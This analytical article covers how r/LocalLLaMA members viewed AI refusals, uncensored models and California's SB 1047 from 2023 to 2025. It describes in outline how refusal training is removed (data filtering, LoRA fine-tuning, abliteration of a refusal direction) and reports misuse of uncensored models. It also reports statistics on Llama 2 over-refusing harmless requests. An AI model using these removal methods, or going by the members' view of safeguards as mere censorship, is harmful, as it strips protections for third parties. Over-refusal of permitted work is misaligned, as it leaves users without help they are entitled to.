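# How r/LocalLLaMA viewed AI safety, censorship and regulation, 2023 to 2025

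## The forum and the evidence for what its members thought

r/LocalLLaMA is a forum on the discussion site Reddit for people who run language models on their own computers. It dates from March 2023 and takes its name from LLaMA, a family of models that Meta, the owner of Facebook, had announced two weeks earlier. Between 2023 and 2025 many of its members took a hostile view of much that goes under the name of AI safety. They called a model's refusals "censorship", doubted that freely downloadable models could bring about a catastrophe, and opposed laws that they expected to restrict such models, among them California's SB 1047 and the EU's AI Act. Other members disagreed with them. Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026), in *Open AI in the Wild*, made the most detailed study of the forum, and general statements about its members' opinions rest largely on their work.

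### From a leak to a forum

According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), dated 24 February, the company would grant access to the model case by case to academics, people in government and civil society, and industry laboratories, under a non-commercial licence. Meta said these limits were partly meant to prevent misuse. On 3 March someone posted a torrent of the model (a link for peer-to-peer downloading) on the message board 4chan, and AI communities passed it on, as reported in Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. Five days later Fortune (2023) described an argument between critics, who thought open systems made manipulation by bad actors more likely, and advocates of open research, who hoped the leak would push developers to build safeguards. The forum's earliest posts date from that same week, when the argument was already under way.

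Even the smallest LLaMA model was too large for most home graphics cards. It had seven billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and at 16 bits each they take up 14 gigabytes. Rounding each number to 4 bits, a technique called quantization, reduces that to 3.5 gigabytes but loses some accuracy. In March 2023 the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a program whose stated goal was to run LLaMA in this 4-bit form on a MacBook. In *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI*, Willison credits llama.cpp with making local models possible on consumer hardware. On 11 March, Willison (2023) guessed in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment* that LLaMA would end up as a proof of concept unless Meta relaxed its licence.

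The first members mostly discussed installation, according to *LocalLLaMA posts*, an archive of the forum. A pinned guide listed how much graphics memory each model needed. The smallest needed 10 gigabytes at 8 bits and 6 at 4 bits, which an ordinary gaming card could supply. The largest, with 65 billion parameters, needed 80 gigabytes at 8 bits and 40 at 4 bits. One member who ran the smallest model on only a desktop processor reported 160 milliseconds per token (a word or piece of a word), or about six tokens a second.

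### Base models, fine-tunes and safety training

The guide's author also warned newcomers that LLaMA, unlike ChatGPT, was a base model, which Meta had trained only to continue text. The most likely continuation of a question may be an answer, but it may also be more questions, as on an exam sheet. Users therefore had to word a prompt so that the answer they wanted was the most likely continuation. One early member spent about eight hours getting nothing usable, then began the prompt with a long description of a polite scientific chatbot and got much better replies, although the model still made up the user's side of the conversation and generated arguments between the two sides.

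Fine-tuning dealt with this by training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, in this case instructions paired with good responses. On 13 March 2023 researchers at Stanford presented Alpaca, a fine-tune of the smallest LLaMA. A forum member put the cost at less than $500 for the data and less than $100 for the training, which took three hours on eight data-centre processors. Members were soon sharing a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on to them. According to one post, it needed 24 gigabytes of memory, which a single high-end gaming card could provide.

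Safety training is further training that teaches a model to decline requests the developer considers harmful. A company that sells access to a model over the internet keeps the weights on its own machines, and its customers must accept whatever the training produced. Once a developer has published the weights, anyone with the hardware can train them again, or alter them directly, until the model stops refusing, and the developer cannot take the release back. Lee and colleagues note that the safety literature treats this as a danger of open release, but they found users who sought it out as a benefit.

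"Open weights" is a narrower idea than "open source", and members argued about the difference. Some of those whom Lee and colleagues call purists used "open source" only if a developer also published the training data and code, so that others could rebuild the model. Other purists thought open code for running a model was enough. Pragmatists answered that hardly anyone could afford to retrain a large model, and that the weights were the useful part. Choksi, Mandel and Benthall (2025), in *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models*, describe how people can run open models locally, inspect them and fine-tune them for purposes that large technology companies may not share.

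### Who joined, and why

*A Software Engineering Perspective on Testing Large Language Models* (Hudson, Jit and colleagues, 2024) placed r/LocalLLaMA in the top five percent of Reddit forums by size and noted that its posts ranged well beyond Llama, to technology policy and the closed models of OpenAI and Anthropic. By 28 April 2025 the forum was in the top one percent. Lee and colleagues describe its members as a mixture of casual users, enthusiasts and people who worked in the industry, some of whom sold custom models or installations to businesses. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that the forum's comments were one of only two evaluations of language models that he pretty much trusted.

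Beyond that, little is known about who the members were. Reddit's users tend to be younger than the general population and are more often male. On r/LocalLLaMA, 99 percent of those who wrote had no "flair", an optional label that users can add to identify themselves.

Members' reasons for running models at home are better documented. One reason was stability, since a model on a member's own disk does not change unless they change it. One member complained that unannounced updates to ChatGPT had repeatedly broken working prompts. Another reason was privacy. One member was using a model in connection with therapy and did not want patients' words to leave the building, and others did not want to give their code and documents to a company that would profit from them. Many liked to tinker, and could do so on hardware they already owned without paying for each use. Some wanted a model that would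 write horror or erotic fiction without refusing.

Members' calculations differed on whether running a model at home was cheaper than paying for a hosted service. One member calculated that processing eight billion tokens at home had used $20 of electricity, while the cheapest hosted service would have charged $400. Another calculated that an Apple laptop would have to run a small model at full capacity for six years to save enough in OpenAI fees to cover its price. Both can be right, since the first calculation leaves out the price of the machine.

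Some researchers outside the forum share these motives. *Can AI interview?* (2026) describes a system that social scientists built for conducting research interviews, and defends the use of local models on grounds of confidentiality, easier compliance with European data protection law, and protection against hosted models that change without notice during a study. The political scientist Hegghammer (2026), in *Are local LLMs worth it?*, wanted to process jihadi propaganda safely and spent £1,500 on two used graphics cards in 2024. Hegghammer now calls the effort "a bit of a failure". The local models improved, but those in data centres stayed well ahead, and Hegghammer has moved to large open-weight models that independent providers host cheaply. Open-weight models are not always run locally, because some are free to download but far too large for a desktop computer.

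Running a model locally does keep prompts away from a cloud provider. But *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026), a study of consumer tools of the kind forum members use, finds that confidentiality also depends on which models the software will load, how long it holds data in memory, what it writes to disk, and how well it separates connected programs from each other.

### How Lee and colleagues studied the forum

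Choksi and colleagues found that only 8.5 percent of the 1.1 million models they studied on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, had any discussion there. Users move on when a better model appears. A forum that outlasts individual models is therefore a more promising place to learn what users think, which is partly why Lee and colleagues chose r/LocalLLaMA.

The researchers collected posts and comments from 10 March 2023 to 30 January 2025. After removing bots, one-word replies and everything that users or moderators had deleted, they had 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments. This was too much to read closely, so they used topic modelling as a filter. Software turned each post into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then grouped posts with similar numbers. This gave 56 topics, of which the researchers kept 23 that bore on their questions, including a catch-all group for posts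 that fitted nowhere else. The catch-all group held 23,123 posts, or 44 percent of the total.

Within the chosen topics, the researchers looked at the 50 posts with the most comments and dropped those concerned only with closed models, operating-system trouble or particular hardware. This left 55 threads on openness and the reasons for adopting open models, and 79 on how members developed things together. One researcher then read the threads and labelled passages by theme, revising the labels along the way. The rest of the team discussed the labels and any disagreements in regular meetings.

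For the threads on openness and adoption, the labels that matter most here, with the largest themes for comparison, came out as follows.

| Theme | Times coded | Relevant subthemes |
|---|---|---|
| Open source | 314 | Regulation, 85 |
| Tinkering | 284 | Building tools, 219 |
| Cost | 144 | Economies of scale, 54 |
| Privacy | 129 | Sensitive data, 89 |
| Roleplay | 42 | Roleplay good, 24; bad because of risk, 2 |
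| Censorship | 34 | Models shouldn't be censored, 26; uncensored models portray people more accurately, 8 |
| Risk | 20 | Perceived risk high, 14; perceived risk low, 14 |

### Reading the counts

The way the threads were sampled affects the table's figures, so they can't show that members cared more than twice as much about regulation as about censorship. The researchers searched for threads about openness, where regulation is a natural subject, and took the busiest of them. Only one of the 363 posts in the topic of story-writing models, where one would expect refusals to come up constantly, reached the sample. Threads announcing two well-known uncensored models, WizardLM-13B-Uncensored and Lexi, were included, but among the 79 on development. The coder used a different set of labels for those threads, covering how members asked for help and improved each other's work but not censorship,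 so anything people wrote there about refusals is missing from the 34.

The labels also mix opinions, such as "Models shouldn't be censored", with topics, such as "regulation". The count of 85 for regulation does not separate supporters from opponents, though the passage Lee and colleagues quote as an example and their summary of the discussion are both hostile to regulation. All 34 passages on censorship fall under two subthemes, neither of which covers the view that some refusals are reasonable. Perhaps nobody in those threads held that view, or perhaps the single coder, who built the list of labels while reading, never created a label for it.

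The evidence on risk is the hardest to interpret. Lee and colleagues write that members in their sample had a low perception of the risk of misuse, yet their table shows equal numbers of passages rating risk high and low. The examples suggest that this is possible because members were rating different risks. The "high" passage concerns companion apps that isolate lonely people and harvest their data, while the "low" one concerns scams, which its author thinks would happen without language models. Neither is about engineered pathogens or human extinction, so the number 20 is almost no evidence of whether members feared a catastrophe.

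Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. It gives the sample as 134 posts and 2,270 comments in one place and 124 posts and 14,813 comments in another, while the posts listed by topic add up to 132. The comment counts may differ because the smaller one includes only comments that received a label. The risk subthemes sum to 28 against a stated total of 20. Eight passages carrying both labels would account for that difference, and double labelling would also explain small mismatches under cost and data. These discrepancies don't affect what members wrote, but they are a good reason not to calculate percentages from the table.

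The sampled threads contain comments by 5,647 people, about nine percent of everyone who commented during the period. Half of them left only one comment in these threads, while a small core wrote much more. The comments don't show the views of people who read the forum but never write, and votes, the other obvious measure of opinion on Reddit, come only from those who vote. A member who stopped visiting because they found the prevailing view of safety tiresome would also be missing.

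The study firmly establishes that these views existed, that members gave reasons for them, and that they came up repeatedly in some of the forum's busiest discussions over nearly two years. The collection ends on 30 January 2025, days after the release of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model that rivalled the best closed ones. It therefore excludes members' reactions to the EU's duties for general-purpose AI models, which began to apply in August 2025, and to gpt-oss, the open-weight models that OpenAI published the same month.

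## Refusals called censorship, and the models made to stop refusing, 2023 to 2024

In May 2023 the developer Eric Hartford published WizardLM-13B-Uncensored, an early example of an uncensored model, which is one trained or altered so that it rarely refuses. The original WizardLM was a fine-tune of LLaMA. According to the new version's Hugging Face page, QuixiAI's *WizardLM 13B Uncensored*, its training data left out answers that contained "alignment / moralizing" so that users could later add any kind of alignment, meaning the values and limits a model gets from its training. Members of r/LocalLLaMA discussed the release in a busy thread. Some of the interest in such models was practical, and Lee and colleagues quote a member asking for a step-by-step guide to installing "the 7b uncensored".

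### Hartford's arguments

In *Uncensored Models*, an essay from the same month, Hartford traced the refusals in early fine-tunes to ChatGPT. Developers had trained their models on answers collected from ChatGPT, and some of those answers were refusals. In one, the user posed a spy puzzle that involved hiding the message "MEET ME TONIGHT" in a list of quotations about success, and ChatGPT declined to assist with espionage. A model trained on such examples learns when to refuse and how to word the refusal.

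In the essay, Hartford called it "unarguably a good thing" for a public chatbot to resist explaining how to make bombs or methamphetamine, and wrote that refusals give a company legal and political protection. The essay's case for uncensored models is mostly about people who run a model themselves.

Hartford's case was partly cultural. He thought ChatGPT followed American popular culture and law and leaned towards progressive politics, and that the fine-tunes inherited this outlook. He argued that Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims should each be able to have their own model. A reader commented under the essay that refusals are fairly easy to spot in training data, but that whoever deletes "biased" answers must first decide which ones are biased, and may only tilt the model in another direction.

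Hartford also complained that refusals block legitimate uses. A novelist may need characters who torture and murder, as in *Game of Thrones*. Erotic roleplay is legal even if other people disapprove. Someone may wonder how to build a bomb without intending to build one. The bomb example is weaker than the other two, because a model usually can't tell a curious person from a dangerous one, so it will give both the same answer.

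Hartford also argued from ownership. A toaster, a car and a knife do what their owner wants, and he thought a model on the owner's computer should do the same. He ends the essay by telling users that they are responsible for what they do with the output. This is a good answer to a company that wants to protect users from themselves, but it is less convincing about harm to others, since irresponsible people can download a published model too.

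Hartford's last argument, a technical one, is that people who want to build their own values into a model need to start with one that follows instructions but doesn't already have someone else's values. A base model won't work because it only continues text.

Commenters on Hugging Face, outside the forum, were less careful. *THIS MODEL IS UNETHICAL*, a thread there about an uncensored model, opens with a mock threat to call "the internet police". Several people joined the joke, and one wrote that people should be free to choose their own values. Another was puzzled that the model still refused some test questions and seemed to need "some reassurance" before it would answer.

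### Llama 2 and the word "kill"

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 as a base version, which had no safety training and did not refuse requests, and a chat version, which had a great deal of safety training. Users soon found that the chat version refused harmless requests.

Zhong's *‘Llama 2 went on a rampage about political correctness’* collects complaints from Reddit, without naming the forums. One user asked for help renaming files to end in ".mp4", and Llama 2 called this harmful and unethical. Another asked for a song about a girlfriend's beauty, got a lecture, and concluded that the model "wants to be a teacher instead of a tool". The model also refused to write a story with a sad ending. But Zhong's examples also include refusals to list the ingredients of methamphetamine and thermite, which many people would consider reasonable. The complaints therefore covered both over-refusal,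 which is declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, and refusals that Meta presumably intended.

Meta had reported a false refusal rate of about 0.05 percent on its "helpfulness" dataset. *Llama We Doing This Again?*, a critical review on LessWrong, called such a rate absurd. A commenter on that discussion site, where many people worry about AI risk, replied that the figure could be accurate for that dataset but not for real use. Few prompts in an ordinary collection look dangerous, so few trigger a false refusal.

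For *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, such as how to kill weeds or where to buy a can of coke, and 200 unsafe questions for contrast. Three of the researchers, with two assigned to each question, sorted the answers into compliance, full refusal and partial refusal. In a partial refusal, a model might object to "killing time" at an airport and then suggest ways to pass it. The team ran some models both with and without a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. The refusal rates on the safe questions were as follows.

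| Model | Full refusal | Partial refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 chat, 70 billion parameters, with its original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% |
| The same model without a system prompt | 14% | 15.6% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, without a system prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| The same model with a safety prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% |

Llama 2 did worst on questions whose context made them safe. With the original system prompt, it fully refused 24 of these 25 questions. When the researchers asked how to kill someone in *Call of Duty*, it declined to help harm anyone "in a video game or in real life". Röttger and colleagues concluded that the model reacted more to particular words than to the question's meaning.

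Removing the system prompt cut full refusals by almost two thirds. Anyone who ran the model locally could do this without changing the weights, and Meta itself dropped the prompt after criticism from Röttger and colleagues, among others. The remaining refusals were erratic. The model would now explain how to build a weapon in *Minecraft* but would not help a user beat their partner at checkers.

These figures support the complaint about Llama 2, but not the broader view that any refusal training makes a model useless. Mistral's model hardly ever refused a safe question, but it complied with even the most unsafe ones. GPT-4 refused all but one of the unsafe questions and still fully answered more than nine in ten of the safe ones. The figures also don't show how often Llama 2 refused ordinary users, because Röttger and colleagues designed every question to be tricky.

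### What changed with Llama 3

When Meta (2024) announced Llama 3 on 18 April, it said that better training methods had "substantially reduced false refusal rates", but gave no number. *Llama 3 is not very censored* (2024), posted the next day by Ollama, which makes a program for running local models, said Llama 3 had less than a third of Llama 2's false refusals. Ollama compared the smallest model from each generation. Llama 2 would not help the user "kill time at the airport", while Llama 3 offered a list of ideas. Llama 2 also called a request for code to format a hard drive unethical. Llama 3 wrote the code and warned the user to back up the data first.

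Academic tests gave similar results. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, report that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 could answer nearly all of the safe XSTest questions properly, so they built a harder test by using a language model to rewrite harmful prompts into harmless ones that still looked suspicious. Across 32 models, newer versions generally refused fewer harmless prompts than the ones they replaced. But models that rejected a larger share of harmful prompts also tended to reject a larger share of harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Members who said that safety training kept them from getting useful answers were right about most models of the time, even if the problem was shrinking. A later test, *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025), found that Llama 3.3 refused 5.4 percent of 340 safe prompts. Its questions differ from those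 in XSTest, so the result is not directly comparable with Llama 2's 38 percent.

A commenter on the LessWrong review had predicted that Llama 2's false refusals would drive people with no bad intentions to uncensored versions. Interest in uncensored models did not drop after Llama 3, although it should have if false refusals had been their main attraction. Members of r/LocalLLaMA discussed Lexi, an uncensored version of Llama 3, and Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, found that releases of uncensored models grew most in the second half of 2024. Part of that growth must have come from the larger number of new models available to modify, but many people apparently wanted a model that never refused, not just one that refused more sensibly.

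### What members of the forum argued

Lee and colleagues found the same attitude in the threads they read. Members wanted to set their own standards and called the safety filters of closed models "paternalistic". One compared a model with limited outputs to "a dull knife that can't cut". In a thread about what people wanted from a future version of Gemma, Google's open-weight family, one suggestion was to relax its content filters.

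Fiction was a common reason for wanting models that didn't refuse, from horror stories to erotic roleplay, in which the user and the model write a sexual scene together. Members defended erotic roleplay as an outlet and a safer alternative to conventional pornography. One woman preferred it because she found pornography unemotional and too focused on male viewers, and because the women in it seemed to be in pain. Others argued that demand for sexual content had always driven the development of new technology.

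One member said that erotic roleplay with language models "weirds me out", but did not want to stop people if it helped the technology. Someone who had long written such scenes with other people saw no point in doing it with a program that "never understands or cares for anything". Another warned that roleplay is a poor substitute for company and could distort how a person sees others, partly because models are so agreeable. Approval was still much more common than either objection.

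Some members also believed that uncensored models reason better. The member Lee and colleagues quote argued that people naturally use sexual language when they flirt or date, so a model that must avoid it becomes worse. Avoiding such language could make a model's imitation of people less lifelike, but it is hard to see why it would affect mathematics or programming.

The trade press made a similar claim in 2023. Analytics India Magazine's *Uncensored Models Outperform Aligned Language Models* cited a leaderboard on which one of Hartford's models stood near the top, and attributed this to an "alignment tax", the ability a model loses when developers train it to behave well. But models on a leaderboard differ in much more than their refusals, so their rankings can't show whether refusing makes a model more or less capable. Röttger and colleagues noted that in December 2023 GPT-4 led two other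 leaderboards, while the Mistral model that almost never refused was thirtieth on one of them.

A fairer test compares a model with a copy of itself that no longer refuses. *LoRA fine-tuning efficiently undoes safety training* reports this comparison for Llama 2 chat. After further training, the largest version refused fewer than one percent of harmful prompts. Its general performance did not suffer, but it did not reason any better either. The experiment therefore doesn't support the claim that an uncensored model reasons better, though it can't entirely rule out an alignment tax, because removing refusals afterwards may not restore an ability that safety training has already damaged.

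### Abliteration

Hartford's method required further training. In June 2024 Arditi, Obeso and colleagues published *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, the research behind another approach, which became known as abliteration. While a model processes a prompt, its internal activity at any moment is a long list of numbers, and a "direction" is a particular pattern across that list. The researchers traced refusal largely to one such pattern. The model tends to refuse when the pattern is strong and to comply when it is suppressed. Abliteration edits a finished model's weights to suppress the pattern permanently, without ordinary retraining.

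The edit weakens refusal in general, so it affects mistaken refusals of harmless requests as well as refusals to help with murder. It can also damage the model. Sokhansanj tested 20 modified models, some of them abliterated and others fine-tuned or merged from several models, and found that 0.6 percent of their responses were errors and 2.6 percent were nonsense. Five unmodified models produced neither. The comparison may exaggerate the damage, because all the prompts were unsafe and the unmodified models mostly gave short refusals, which leave little room for errors or nonsense. Sokhansanj also writes that modified models do about as well as the originals on harmless tasks, but this test included none.

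The modified models complied, fully or partly, with an average of 80.0 percent of the 50 unsafe prompts, compared with 19.2 percent for the unmodified models. Modification increased compliance least on prompts that asked for biased content.

### How many there are

Sokhansanj counted uncensored models by searching Hugging Face for words such as "uncensored", "unfiltered" and "roleplay". By 9 September 2025 the search had found 8,608 repositories (the pages that hold a model's files), with 43.1 million recorded downloads. These were a small share of the site's more than two million models, and one popular model from the Chinese company Alibaba had 38.4 million downloads. More than half of the repositories used a file format suited to home computers.

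Many of the 8,608 repositories hold compressed copies of a model that someone else made, and a search for "roleplay" also catches models whose makers never tried to remove refusals. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a report from the AI security company 10a Labs, separates originals from copies. It counted 3,471 originals and 8,164 compressed copies between January 2024 and early March 2026, or 2.4 copies for each original. These totals are approximate too, because a language model did the sorting and no person checked its accuracy.

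Much of this growth came after the Llama 2 complaints. 10a Labs estimates that people released about 89 originals a month before November 2025 and about 338 a month afterwards, once software had automated abliteration, which had previously required some knowledge of how models work internally.

### The case against, and the members' reply

Critics of open release object above all that it cannot be undone. The LessWrong reviewer shared the forum's low opinion of Llama 2's refusals, but was more troubled that the model "cannot be unreleased or fully patched". Users of ordinary open-source software want security holes closed, and openness helps them do so, but many users want to keep a hole that lets them get forbidden answers from a model. The reviewer also noted that Meta's testers had attacked the model only with prompts, though anyone who downloaded it could retrain it. The reviewer considered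 Llama 2 itself harmless, but feared a later, more capable model that people could go on modifying for years.

Later events support the point about permanence. 10a Labs describes an account that published 936 compressed models and later disappeared from Hugging Face, though copies of its models remained elsewhere. Removing safety training is also cheap. Sokhansanj cites a team that removed most of it from a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200.

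There is also evidence of misuse. *Malla* (2024), a study of malicious services built on language models, found two projects that used Pygmalion-13B, an open-weight model popular for roleplay, and another service that ran on an uncensored version of Llama 2. 10a Labs found 1,643 public software projects that used or recommended uncensored models, and classed 411, a quarter, as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. The malicious category covers hacking, fraud and malware, but also content that "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", which could include material that is merely offensive. Of all the projects, general chatbots were the largest group, at 37 percent, and 92 projects were for sexual roleplay or stories. These numbers don't measure how many people used the software or whether anyone came to harm.

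According to Lee and colleagues, members of r/LocalLLaMA replied that bad actors will exist whether or not models are available, and that if trusted sites stopped hosting these models, people would get them from torrents and other sources that are harder to trust. *Malla* gives the first reply some support. Two of the four uncensored models it lists were OpenAI's Davinci-002 and Davinci-003, and keeping their weights private had not kept them out of malicious services.

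But the reply doesn't address how much easier an uncensored model makes a bad actor's work. In Sokhansanj's test, which included requests to write messages for online scams, unmodified models complied with almost none of the harmful requests and modified models complied with more than 75 percent. A scammer who can't write well in the victim's language may gain a good deal from this, though one who already writes convincing messages gains little.

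## Catastrophic risk and California's SB 1047, 2023 to 2024

Some researchers and legislators worried more about mass casualties than about the fraud, hacking and offensive text described so far. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) accepted that openness had done more good than harm for most software. But it argued that some models likely to appear soon could be so dangerous that developers should not publish the weights, at least at first. Such a model might help someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. Once the weights were public, the developer could not withdraw the model or stop others from removing its safety training.

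### Bad actors and marginal risk

This argument persuaded few members of r/LocalLLaMA. One wrote that scammers' use of one AI was no reason to regulate all AI the same way. According to Lee and colleagues, members gave the same reply to regulators and to other critics of open models, which was that bad actors will exist anyway.

The strength of this reply depends on how much a model adds to what a bad actor could already do. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, called this the marginal risk of an open model, compared with closed models and with older tools such as web search. To estimate it, they asked how an attack would work, how common it already was, what defences existed, what the model added, and how easily the defences could adapt. They judged the marginal risk low for software that finds security holes, partly because defenders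 can use it too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open image generators had made these much easier to produce. They also found that most earlier studies of misuse had not made this comparison.

Members were therefore right that a list of possible crimes proves little about open models. But the argument that "bad actors exist anyway" holds only if the marginal risk is zero, and the fake images show that it sometimes isn't. For the worst harms, such as biological weapons, Kapoor and colleagues thought there was too little evidence to settle the matter, and that lack of evidence justifies neither confidence nor alarm.

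The members were also judging the models of 2023 and 2024. Later models are more capable, so a judgement that was correct then may be out of date. Some members rated the risks as high, but Lee and colleagues quote nobody from the forum who feared a catastrophe.

### Enforcement and untrusted downloads

Some members thought publishing weights was itself a defence against regulation. One wrote that "enforcement becomes pointless" once a model is in circulation, and that companies that release weights are making it harder to legislate against AI at all. Seger and colleagues agree that nobody can control a model after its release, but conclude that any effective rule has to apply to the developer beforehand. The members' argument is strong against a law that tries to take a model back from people who already have it, but it doesn't show that a law couldn't prevent the next release.

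The members' other prediction, that a ban would drive people to torrents and other untrusted sources, was a practical worry. The busy threads that Lee and colleagues sampled include a security advisory about GGUF, the file format that many local models use, and a warning about malicious GGUF files. Members also knew that people would use torrents, because the original LLaMA had spread that way.

A ban would still deter some people, because many users won't go looking for a torrent. A malicious file also endangers the person who downloads it, while Seger and colleagues were concerned with harm to everyone else. A legislator could therefore accept the members' prediction and still think a ban worthwhile.

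### Which models SB 1047 covered

In early 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator in California, introduced SB 1047, a bill requiring developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophic harm. One of its sponsors was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, headed by the computer scientist Dan Hendrycks. According to Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, Hendrycks saw an 80 percent chance that powerful AI would pose an existential risk within years. The state Senate approved an early version of the bill in May by 32 votes to 1, and both houses passed the final version at the end of August.

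The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a new model as a "covered model" if its training took more than 10^26 operations and that computing cost more than $100 million. A fine-tune was covered only if it started from a covered model, used at least 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Anyone who fine-tuned below these thresholds was not a "developer" under the bill and had none of a developer's duties.

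A hobbyist's fine-tune falls far below these numbers. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, roughly two to compute the model's prediction and four to work out how to correct the weights. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens therefore takes about 6 × 8×10^9 × 10^8, or 4.8×10^18 operations, which is about one six-millionth of the threshold. To reach the threshold with a model of that size, a member would have to train it on 625 trillion tokens. Even then the bill would not apply, because the original 8-billion-parameter model was not covered.

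| Training run or threshold | Operations |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens | 4.8×10^18 |
| Fine-tuning a 405-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens | 2.4×10^20 |
| SB 1047's threshold for fine-tunes of covered models | 3×10^25 |
| Training Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest open model in 2024 | 3.8×10^25 |
| SB 1047's threshold for new models | 10^26 |

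The bill also covered only a narrow set of harms. Its definition of "critical harm" included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with little human oversight in ways that would be crimes if a person did them. Other harms counted only if they were comparably grave. The bill did not cover erotic fiction, rude jokes or ordinary scams.

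The definition included a version of the marginal-risk test. It excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harms to which the covered model did not materially contribute. Some members argued that a model merely repeats what is already on the internet, a point the legislature had accepted.

### The "kill switch"

Under SB 1047, a developer would have to protect a covered model against theft, write a safety plan and publish a redacted copy of the plan before training the model. Before releasing the model, the developer would have to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and could not release it if the risk was unreasonable. Outside auditors would check compliance every year from 2026. The developer would have 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of the weights, to the state's Attorney General.

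The most specific objection on r/LocalLLaMA was to the duty to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". Lee and colleagues report that members called this a "kill switch" and considered it incompatible with open-source distribution. Meta could not let people download a model if it had to be able to switch off every copy.

The final text did not require this. The California Legislature defined a full shutdown as stopping a covered model's training and the copies and derivatives "controlled by a developer". A copy on a member's own computer is not under Meta's control, so Meta could have met the requirement and still published the weights. Wiener amended the bill several times, and Understanding AI noted in July 2024 that some critics were attacking provisions he had already removed. Members may have been reacting to an earlier draft, but Lee and colleagues don't date the objection.

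The bill would also have required companies that rent out very large computing clusters to identify customers who used enough computing power to train a covered model, and to be able to cut them off. A cluster counted only if it could perform at least 10^20 operations a second. A high-end gaming card performs about 10^14, so a subreddit member would have needed about a million of them to reach that threshold.

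### Liability and Meta's next model

A more serious objection was that SB 1047 would frighten the companies whose models hobbyists used, even if it left hobbyists themselves alone. The Attorney General could sue a developer whose violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety. The penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30 percent for a later violation. For a model just over the $100 million threshold, the maximum penalties would be about $10 million and then $30 million, plus damages.

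Understanding AI explained why this was a particular problem for open weights. If Meta were responsible for versions whose refusals other people had removed, its only safe option might be not to publish. The article compared this to asking truck manufacturers to certify that nobody would ever fill a truck with explosives. It also doubted that a court would let Meta weigh a model's benefits, such as helping defenders find security holes, against its part in an attack. Given this uncertainty, a cautious legal department would probably advise against release.

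Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who helped develop the training method behind today's language models, had made a similar criticism in June. Wiener was then proposing to free a model's original developer from liability only if someone else had fine-tuned the model with more than 25 percent of the original computing power. In *What policy makers need to know about AI*, Howard (2024) gave the example of Dolphin, an uncensored fine-tune of the Chinese model Qwen 2. Qwen 2's answers called reports of detention camps in Xinjiang a lie, while Dolphin's described the detention of a million or more people. The fine-tuning had taken about 0.03 percent as long as the original training. Under the 25 percent rule, Qwen's developer would have been responsible for answers that someone else had trained into the model against the developer's wishes.

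Howard wanted legislators to regulate deployment, meaning the use of a model in a working product, but not the release of weights. He argued that weights are a list of numbers and do nothing until someone runs them. His approach would protect open models completely, but it would remove the only chance for a rule to prevent the worst misuse, because someone planning a biological attack won't register a product or submit it for testing. The proposal is attractive only if the catastrophic risk is small, so it can't settle the dispute about that risk.

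Wiener told a sceptical audience at Y Combinator, a company that funds start-ups, that he supported open source and did not aim to shut it down. This answered a charge about his motives, while the critics were talking about the bill's effects. His amendments were a better reply:

- The Senate's version had also covered any model that performed as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. As training methods improved, this would have brought in smaller and cheaper models, eventually perhaps ones that people run at home. Wiener removed it and added the $100 million minimum, which regulators could not lower.
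- The fixed thresholds for fine-tuning replaced the 25 percent rule. MultiState's *California Committee Advances Major AI Legislation But with Changes* described the exemption for fine-tunes under $10 million as a nod to open-source advocates.
- A developer no longer had to give "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe, only to take "reasonable care". In judging this, a court would consider how good the safety plan was, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with other developers' plans.

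Some changes made the bill milder, but at least one made it stricter. An analysis for the California Assembly listed a proposal for outside audits starting in 2028, and the final text moved the start to 2026.

The final wording on fine-tunes may have protected Meta more than the critics realised. The bill made developers responsible for "derivatives" of their models, but its literal wording covered a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. A $200 fine-tune that removed a model's refusals would not have counted. Meta would still have had to consider such fine-tunes in advance, because its safety plan had to describe how it tested for the risks of later modifications, including the removal of safeguards. A lawyer could not have been sure how a court would interpret these provisions together.

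None of Meta's models was affected in 2024. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July, took about 3.8×10^25 operations to train, less than half the main threshold, though well above the EU's lower one. But a successor with three times as much training would have exceeded the main threshold. Few members could have run such a model themselves, since even the 405-billion-parameter model needs about 200 gigabytes of memory at 4 bits per parameter, far more than most home computers have. If Meta had withheld it, they would still have been affected indirectly, because developers use the output of large models to train small ones. Understanding AI warned of a market in which the best models were all closed and the open ones were much weaker.

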